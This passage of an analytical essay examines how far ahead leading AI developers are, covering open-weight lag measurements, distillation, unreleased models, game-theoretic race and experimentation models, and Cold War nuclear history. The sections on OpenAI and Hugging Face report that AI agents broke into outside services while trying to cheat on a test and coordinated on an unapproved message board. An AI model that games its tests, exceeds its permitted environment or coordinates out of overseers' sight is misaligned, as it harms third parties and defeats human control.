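The best public evidence on current lags comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on an index of general ability and found when a closed model on public sale had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo.

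Other comparisons use different tests. Epoch AI calculated the average lag on its capabilities index and later compared models separately on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of several models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis, compared nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones.

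| Comparison | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 models | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4–6 months |
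| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8–10 months |

The lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and a follower that trains its model on a leader's answers to well-known problems may do this unintentionally. Private tests are therefore probably the better guide, though the analysis in the last two rows may be out of date.

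The lag also depends on the date on which it is measured. Kimi matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 52 days before Moonshot started selling access to Kimi on 23 October. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release.

The leader's closest follower may be another large American company rather than an open-weight developer. On another index, Willison reports October scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi and 53 for each of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Judged by the models they sell, the largest American companies are close together, so none of them can count on having the same lead of several months over the others that it has over most open-weight models.

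### How much of the catching up is copying

Anthropic's essay accuses Chinese developers of using American models as research tools and of collecting the models' outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have also condemned this kind of distillation. Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells the models and wants tighter export controls. But some of its evidence comes from China, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that Chinese developers rely on. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls.

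Moonshot denies that its earlier model, Kimi K3, owed its gains to distillation. The company attributed them to its own changes to the model's design, according to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. She Zongming adds that Moonshot improved Kimi again after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, which would be hard to explain if all of Kimi's gains came from copying.

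The dates partly support Moonshot. If training a new model from scratch takes about three months, Moonshot must have started on K3.1 Pro before it could study Fable 5.1. It could still have used Fable 5.1's outputs in the last, shorter stages of training, or outputs from older Claude models throughout. Followers probably make discoveries of their own and also use distillation to save time.

Theft could give a follower much more than distillation does. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes stealing a model's weights, which are just a large computer file, from stealing the key technical ideas behind it. He argued in 2024 that AI companies protected both about as well as an ordinary software start-up.

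A follower that steals the weights can immediately use the leader's current model for research, if it has the chips. But the weights don't show how the leader made the model, and they go out of date when the leader trains a better one. At the pace that TasteVal measured, the follower's research model would be half as efficient as the leader's after three months. Stolen ideas take longer to use, because the follower has to train its own model, but they may also help with several later models.

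### Models that rivals never see

All the lags in the table count from the day a model goes on sale. A developer may have used it privately for months by then. The true lead is:

lead = public lag + leader's private period − follower's private period

Suppose the public lag is three months, and the leader uses each model privately for four months before release while the follower does so for one. The leader is then six months ahead. If the leader stopped selling new models, followers would appear to catch up even while they fell further behind.

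Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. OpenAI's staff were using Astra heavily by mid-August 2026, and She Zongming dates its release to September. The gap may be larger now, but outsiders can't tell how many months of lead the unreleased models Mills described provide.

A follower also can't distil a model it can't access. Some of Mills's sources suggest that companies could keep their best models in-house and offer outsiders products built on them, such as tools for science or business. Customers would still benefit, but a rival would probably find it harder to collect useful training data from these products than from the models themselves.

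Rivals can learn about an unreleased model from its published results. If an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that has been open for more than 150 years, the proof would show competitors what the model could achieve, but not how Anthropic had trained it.

An accident in July 2026 had a similar effect. Hugging Face detected a break-in and suspected an AI agent. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, guessed from the agent's sophistication that it came from a frontier developer, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). OpenAI then admitted that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, "even more capable" model, had broken in while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI also said that the agent got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says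 rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

Rivals learned that a stronger model existed and that it could find a previously unknown security flaw by itself. Nobody had broken into OpenAI, and rivals didn't get its weights or methods. The more a developer lets its private models act outside its own computers, the more likely rivals are to learn such things about them.

Companies also control what they say about their research. Anthropic told METR that it had removed information from METR's report that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August.

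The public and private versions differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. A rival could therefore tell that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a lot, but not which changes were responsible.

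Raising money can bring some of this into the open, because a company that needs investors cannot easily keep quiet about a development that would change its value. Cotra points out that Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute over a mathematical proof shows how hard it can be to tell whether a leak mattered. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI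 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of continuous work for a single agent.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem together and had not published their results. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

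If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI needed only word of a promising method and a great deal of compute to finish in four days. A head start in research would then be very easy to lose, because people tend to talk about a result before they publish it. If OpenAI is right, no secret got out, and two groups with similar tools reached similar results at nearly the same time. In that case, better secrecy would not have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which account is true.

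Mathematics also suits fast followers unusually well, because agents can try thousands of approaches at once and need no physical tests. A rival with a similar hint about a new drug or engine would still need weeks or months of testing. Losing the first result did not stop Buckmaster and Alpöge either. On 20 November they released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

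Followers also take a risk when they use a competitor's AI for research, because they send that competitor their questions, drafts and code. They have to trust its promises not to look at this material, even if the competitor keeps those promises. Leaders that mainly use their own models avoid this problem.

### What auditors and officials can see

A developer can keep its work hidden from competitors while showing it to its own government. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary and carry out an accord the companies reached with President Trump on 29 September.

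Such an audit can protect secrets. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, METR saw the confidential evidence and the public got its conclusions. If auditors' findings also reach officials, a company will find it much harder to surprise its own government with a private model, and the government will be able to step in more easily. Foreign governments will learn little more than competitors do, unless an auditor leaks information or a spy recruits one.

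Government checks can lengthen a lead over foreign rivals. O'Brien mentions an order President Trump signed in June 2026 that created a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. During that time, the developer can keep using the model for its own research, while foreign rivals have no outputs to distil.

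## Testing first, waiting, and the cost of failure

A developer that tests first also bears the losses when tests fail. If others can see its results, they can avoid the same mistakes without those losses, which gives them a reason to wait. Fear of coming second discourages waiting and can make companies test too early or too carelessly. Premise 5, that failed trials do not cancel the leader's gain, depends on both pressures, and on how large the losses are and who bears them.

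### Why rivals wait for each other

Economists study this choice with a problem named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In Keller, Rady and Cripps's *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2004), each player divides its time between two options. The safe option pays a known income, *s*. The risky option is either bad, and never pays, or good, and pays at random moments with a higher average income, *g*. It is good for all players or bad for all, and everyone sees all choices and results. In one of the paper's examples, oil companies can work an established site or explore a new one. For an AI company, the safe option might be improving its current product and the risky one a new way of training models.

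The first breakthrough proves that the risky option is good, and everyone switches to it. Until then, each month without a breakthrough lowers the players' belief, *p*, that it is good. Someone who cares only about present income stops testing when *p* falls to *s*/*g*. A patient player continues for longer, because a breakthrough would also bring income later. If *N* players cooperate, they should all stop at:

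*p*\* = μ*s* / [(μ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*]

Here μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces breakthroughs, so a high μ means little patience. Setting *N* to 1 gives the stopping point for a single player.

Suppose *s* = 1, *g* = 3 and μ = 1. The short-sighted player stops when their belief falls to 1/3. A lone patient player stops at 1/5, and two who cooperate stop at 1/7. The cooperating players persist longest because each breakthrough benefits both of them.

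Two rivals give up sooner than is best for them combined. At a belief of 0.14, one more test is just worth its cost to the two players together. But each rival bears the full cost of its own test and gets only half of the benefit, so it prefers to let the other do the testing. Keller and colleagues find that rivals typically stop at 0.20, the same belief at which a lone player would stop, however many rivals there are.

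Rivals also slow down before they stop. If both follow the same strategy in this example, they test full-time only while the belief is above about 0.30. At 0.25, each spends about 14% of its time testing, so together they do nearly three quarters less testing than a single company with no rival, which would still be testing full-time. Rivals learn faster if they take turns and share the testing evenly, but never as fast as they would by cooperating.

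A leader and a follower differ in how well they can test. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) studies two rivals with different technologies for exploring a risky option. The total amount of testing was the same in all the equilibria the paper considers (sets of strategies in which neither player gains by changing its own), and only the speed differed.

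### What the loser gets

In the models discussed so far, a breakthrough by one company helps everyone equally. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) lets the winner and the losers receive different amounts. Companies then do the right amount of testing only if someone else's breakthrough leaves a loser exactly as well off as before. If losers gain, for instance because they can copy the result, companies free-ride. If losers suffer, companies keep working on failing projects because they fear that someone else will succeed.

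The size of the winner's prize doesn't affect this condition. A bigger prize makes companies test more, but it also makes more testing worthwhile.

In the example, the two companies together earn 2 before a breakthrough and 6 after it. If each gets 3 after the breakthrough, they free-ride and stop experimenting when the belief falls to 0.20. If the winner gets 5 and the loser keeps its old income of 1, they stop at 0.14, as cooperating companies would. If the winner takes all 6, leaving the loser without even its safe income, Wu's formulas imply that they continue until the belief is between 0.11 and 0.13.

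The table assumes that the companies start out believing the method has a 50% chance of being good, and that one company testing a good method full-time would take a year on average to produce a breakthrough.

| Who is testing | Belief at which they stop | Total testing before they give up | Chance of missing a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short-sighted company | 0.33 | 8 months | 50% |
| One patient company | 0.20 | 17 months | 25% |
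| Two rivals who share the benefit | 0.20 | 17 months, done more slowly | 25% |
| Two companies that cooperate | 0.14 | 22 months | 17% |
| Two rivals, winner takes all | 0.11–0.13 | 23–25 months | 13–14% |

In this model, sharing the benefit distorts testing more than a winner-takes-all contest does. Rivals who share the benefit do five months too little testing, while rivals in the contest do at most about three months too much. However, the model assumes that a failed test wastes only the time spent on it. If tests can also hurt people outside the race, three extra months could be much more serious.

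These companies are also very impatient, since μ = 1 means they discount the future as fast as breakthroughs arrive. If the discount rate were a tenth of that, a lone company would stop at 0.04 and cooperating ones at 0.02. Free riders would then miss fewer than 5% of good methods. So free riding is least likely to delay research that companies expect to pay off soon, and many companies now expect this of AI.

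### When results are secret

AI companies can often see that a rival is buying chips but not what it learns from them. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) study this situation in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*. Two players take turns choosing, and each sees the other's choices but not their results. The players always test at least as much as they would if the results were public.

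A company that has succeeded with the risky option keeps using it, so a company that sees its rival persist becomes more optimistic. Each company can also hide its lack of success by carrying on, which encourages its rival to run tests that the first company hopes to learn from later. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), puts the upper limit on testing at twice the ideal amount when players don't randomise their choices. For the companies in the table, that limit would be about 43 months of work on a method that never succeeds.

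Secrecy also leads firms to spend money on research that competitors already know is a dead end. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that a firm doesn't tell competitors about its dead ends because it benefits when they work in the wrong direction. In their model, firms also abandon risky projects too early, whereas the players in Renault and colleagues' model tend to persist too long. Whether firms stop too early or too late depends on what rivals can see and how they would divide the gains.

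A leader benefits from keeping its failures secret. Followers don't know which experiments to skip, and they may interpret the leader's continued spending as a sign of success.

### When testing encourages more testing

Waiting isn't always the best response to a rival's tests. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) describes both free riding and an effect that works against it. If others are likely to do more tests later, a company has a reason to test now, because this lets it learn from those tests sooner.

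Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, explain when this encouragement effect occurs. The first company's test must make others more likely to resume testing, and the first company must then learn something useful from their tests. The effect is absent in the example above because one breakthrough settles the question, leaving the first company nothing more to learn from the others. If a bad option can also succeed occasionally, a success is only a hint that the option is good, and the effect returns.

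Research on new training methods is more like the second case. A good result on a small model suggests that a method works, but it may not work on a large one. If a company publishes such a result, others may test the method on large models. The leader then gets answers sooner but has to share them, which helps progress but makes its lead harder to keep.

### First movers and late movers

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery gave the standard account of when firms benefit from being early in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). Their reasons are largely the same as those Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list. Secrecy, scarce resources and switching costs help the pioneer, while free riding and a clearer market help later entrants. Late movers can also gain when technology or demand changes and the pioneer is slow to respond, perhaps because it has invested in old equipment or doesn't want to compete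 with its own products.

In AI, private experiments favour the first mover, whose growing demand for chips may also leave fewer for others. Late movers benefit more from public tests, because they learn what customers will accept and regulators will allow while the pioneer bears the expense.

Followers also have to be able to use what they see. In the bandit model, they can adopt a successful option immediately and at no cost. AI companies can't, and the slower and more expensive it is for them to use a rival's method, the less they gain by waiting.

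### Why fear of losing leads to haste

A company that waits may lose its opportunity to a rival. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two rivals who can gather information before a risky move, such as launching a self-driving car. Gathering information costs money and also takes time, during which the other may move first. Each therefore tries to move slightly earlier than the other, until there may be no time left to gather information. Making tests cheaper doesn't solve this, because a rival could still move first even if the tests were free.

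*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), applies similar reasoning to safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, *M*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

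A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. It considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1 and as good as its own when *e* = 0.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *S*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *S* − Δ. Winning like that is worth at most *S* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth *S*(1 − *e*). It stops trying to overtake when losing is worth at least as much as winning, which happens when:

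*S* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity, there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

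| Setting | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *M* = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *M* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, knowing the rival's progress makes a disaster more likely. When teams know only their own skill, the weaker ones take the biggest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know each other's skill, even a very strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. The third row is an exception because skill varies little and the teams mind losing less.

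### How decisive the race is

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They write *k* for a state's capability minus its safety, and give state 1 this chance of beating state 2:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 in *k* wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. As *m* rises further, even a tiny lead becomes certain to win.

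More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When information about capabilities is public, two states that discover a wide gap compete less, while two that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger in most races, so public information is usually safer than private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer when *m* reaches about 6. A race in which states know nothing about capabilities, including their own, is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own.

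The paper uses the American missile programme of the late 1950s as an example of a race with private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With better information, they might have seen less need to hurry.

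The largest American AI companies sell models of similar ability, so they may be in the situation where public information does the most harm. That depends on how much they think a small lead is worth. A developer that expects a lead of a few months to be decisive has a strong reason to cut corners, even if it is wrong. If small leads rarely decide anything, convincing developers of this could make them more careful.

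Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then has less control over the total risk, so it gains less by being careful. If the two states contribute equally to the risk, they can choose a level of safety half as high when they are full enemies and have no information about capabilities. This version may fit AI better than the original, since followers also run powerful models.

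### People and language models in a race

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do, using pairs of participants recruited online. Each participant acted as a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

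A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The company in front won 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they were tied. A winner, or either company in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

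The rules imply these average earnings over nine rounds for someone who makes the same choice every time:

| Maximum risk | Rival always safe: play safe / unsafe | Rival always unsafe: play safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 / 109 | 5 / 61 |
| 60% | 59 / 49 | 5 / 27 |
| 90% | 59 / 12 | 5 / 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player does better by playing safe than by taking risks if the rival also plays safe, but worse if the rival takes risks. A player who expects the other to take risks may therefore take them too, even if both would do better by playing safe.

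The experiment did not confirm either hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. People made about as many unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict what they chose. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants.

The clearest finding was that players responded to their rival's choices. Among players who were level and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the rival's last choice had been unsafe as when it had been safe. Players also seemed to become more careful when they were ahead and less careful when they fell behind. After a round in which both had chosen safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

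The evidence for this second pattern is weak. The pattern was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It also seems to reverse for players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival. For them, each step of lead went with slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice. Some leaders may relax once they are ahead, while others may keep doing what put them there. Fernández Domingos and Han note that the race was short and simple, and that the risk fell only on the player who took it.

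In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and versions with up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Two with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Some could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the score or miscalculated the likely payoff. Describing the game differently could also change their choices. Simulations with language models are therefore a poor guide to how companies would behave, and these results are a reason to be careful about letting such models advise on a real race.

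### What a failed trial costs and who pays

Players who fail in these games lose time or winnings. Real trials can fail in more ways, and the losses often fall partly on people other than the developer.

| Cost | Who pays | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost computing power and time | The developer | Shortens it by the length of the delay |
| Exposure | The developer | Tells rivals and officials what it can do |
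| Regulation | The developer, and sometimes its competitors | Shortens it if the rules apply to one company, less so if they apply to all |
| Harm to others | Customers, bystanders and other companies | Little, unless courts, customers or officials make the developer pay |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Could end it |

Whether the leader should run a trial can depend on how others would respond to a failure, even if the chance of failure stays the same. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of putting the leader 30 days further ahead, for an expected gain of 27 days. If a failure would delay the leader by two weeks, the expected loss is less than a day and a half, so the trial is well worth running. If a failure would bring a year-long ban, the expected loss is more than 36 days, and the leader should leave the trial to someone else.

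This calculation leaves out harm to others, which a company might also ignore. Companies do too little testing when the benefits spill over to rivals and too much when the harm falls on outsiders, and the same trial can have both effects.

#### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

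The harm to Waymo came mostly from regulation and exposure. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but that record didn't prevent the ban. A company that tests in public needs patient officials as well as a good average safety record.

Competitors learned from the news that handling construction closures and police roadblocks needs more work, without making the mistake themselves. But they didn't get Waymo's sensor and driving data or its experience from those 270 million miles. As of 18 November, the company was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The failure stopped one kind of trial, but Waymo could continue with another, so it probably lost only part of its lead.

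#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills that was meant to stay on OpenAI's own computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hack lasting several days. The agents coordinated it on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

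The failure hurt Hugging Face first, since it had to deal with the break-in. It reported the incident the week before OpenAI said, on 21 July, that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says that the hack caught OpenAI officials unaware, so for a time OpenAI had lost control of its own trial without knowing it.

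The incident also exposed OpenAI to public scrutiny. Within days, people were calling for it to reveal more about what had happened, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. In August, OpenAI published its own findings, which competitors could read for free. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way out and how far OpenAI's safeguards covered internal tests.

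Lost time is the easiest consequence to compare with a lead. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, while smaller training exercises and evaluations continued. Two weeks is about 15% of a three-month lead. The delay to the largest run could use up much more of it, depending on how long the suspension lasts.

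The hack contributed to the delay, but OpenAI might have slowed down anyway, because its tests had also suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. Meanwhile, its smaller experiments continued at a record rate per person running them. The incident was serious for Hugging Face and alarming for everyone else, but there is little sign that it made OpenAI lose its place near the front.

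On this evidence, premise 5 often holds for the developer. Both companies lost time and some freedom to test, but kept most of what they had learned. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and neither involved deaths or lasting loss of control. A worse accident could bring a long ban, or lead another state to threaten or sabotage the project.

### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can use its head start to go more slowly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is further ahead can take more safety precautions and still win. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that a lead of one or two years would leave far more room to deal with the dangers of superintelligence than a lead of one or two months.

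A developer six months ahead could in principle spend almost six months on extra tests and security and still arrive first. Planning to use all that time would be unwise, because the developer doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is. If a developer thinks its lead is three months, but a rival has kept its best model private for two months longer than expected, the true lead is one month. A three-month pause would then put the rival two months ahead. If the rival is also less careful, the pause could make the first very powerful AI more dangerous.

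How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what it postpones. If it delays only a model's release, it loses sales and user feedback, but it can continue its research and rivals can't distil the model. If it stops all training and experiments, its lead shrinks by a day for every day it waits. OpenAI's pause in August was between the two, since it delayed the largest runs and let smaller ones continue.

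By late 2026, some of Mills's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic said that training should stop, while others thought the companies could solve their problems with containing new models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company promised to stop for a particular length of time.

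If all the leading developers paused together, none would have to give up its place. After a three-month pause, a leader that had been three months ahead would still have about the same lead, unless its followers had used the time to study its released models. Developers would need to know that the others had really stopped, which is hard to tell from outside. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could check this if given access to records of what the companies' chips were doing. Chinese developers would need a similar arrangement.

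## What nuclear testing shows about leads and visible experiments

Nuclear testing is the best-documented case of a leader that had to experiment where rivals could see. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded their first bombs in the open air, and each tried to collect fallout from the other's tests. Since the 1990s, Russian archives have made it possible to compare what American scientists feared their tests would reveal with what Soviet scientists learned from them.

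Bostrom's table of Cold War technologies gives these approximate gaps between the first country and the second:

| Technology | Gap |
|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | 49 months |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

The gaps depend on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used some fusion less than ten months after the first American hydrogen bomb test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) calls it a "big boosted fission bomb" and puts the gap at three years, ending with the first Soviet test of a design like the American one. But *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that an aircraft could carry the earlier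 Soviet bomb. The first American device weighed some 80 tons, so the Soviet Union was briefly ahead if the standard is a bomb that an aircraft can carry.

### What the Soviet Union could copy

The United States detonated the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Explosives had to squeeze the bomb's plutonium core evenly from all sides, and the designers didn't trust this method without a full test. They were confident enough in a simpler uranium bomb that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later without testing the design first.

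Soviet spies had reported on the American bomb project during the war. *Trinity at Dubna*, by Reed and Kramish, describes a 1996 conference of Soviet veterans where speakers said that Stalin grasped the bomb's political importance only after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the attack, he made a Soviet bomb the top national priority. The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project, and Soviet scientists used a translation as a textbook. Spies supplied the design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) estimate that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied at the Los Alamos laboratory, saved the Soviets one or perhaps two years.

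Vladimir Barkovsky, a retired intelligence officer, told the conference that practical know-how was much harder to steal. The Soviet Union also needed uranium. It had only about five tonnes in 1945, which is why many Americans thought a Soviet bomb was decades away. It found another 45 tonnes in Germany and soon had 63,000 people working to mine its own. Another 45,000 workers and thousands of prisoners built the first production reactor. Chemists expected their extraction process to purify plutonium a millionfold, but the actual figure was only 860-fold, so they had to develop the process again.

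The Soviet Union took as long as the United States to get from a working reactor to a bomb:

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 49 months |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Time between them | 31 months | 32 months | |

Having the design did not let the Soviet Union shorten the American lead during those years. The lead might have grown without it, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union.

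### Detecting the first Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and President Truman made the test public three weeks later. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* notes that the long-range detection system was ready only just in time. Without it the test might have stayed secret, and American leaders could have kept planning as if they still had a monopoly.

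Debris also contained clues about how the Soviet Union had made its bomb. Reed and Kramish describe how Albert Ghiorso, an American nuclear scientist, confirmed from traces in rainwater that the bomb used plutonium. He measured one form of plutonium that builds up as a reactor runs and worked out that the Soviet reactor had been running for about a year, when it had actually started 14 months before the test. American officials could then estimate how fast the Soviet Union was making material for more bombs.

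### Four years of monopoly

Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not come close to dominating the world.

The United States had very few bombs at first: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Air Force Magazine (2015) notes that even in 1947 none of them was assembled. Assembling one took a team of 39 more than two days. Until 1948 only about 30 bombers had been modified to carry them, all in a single unit in New Mexico.

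American planners also did not know whether an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe.

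Several people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In October 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a confederation that would control atomic weapons and said war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join. In a private letter of 1948 he wrote that he didn't expect the Soviet Union to give in without a war. He thought the war would be worth fighting even though Soviet territory would be out of reach and the first bombs might therefore have to fall on Western Europe. Winston Churchill argued the same year that the West should present its demands before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Reed and Kramish name three American generals, Spaatz, LeMay and Norstad, who favoured "preventive war".

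Truman's government instead offered in 1946 to hand atomic weapons over to an international authority, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. The American monopoly did not deter Soviet forces from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Truman supplied the city by air and refused to transfer custody of the bombs from a civilian agency to the armed forces.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was moral and how much came from the shortage of bombs. By the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had tested one of its own.

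### The argument before the Mike test

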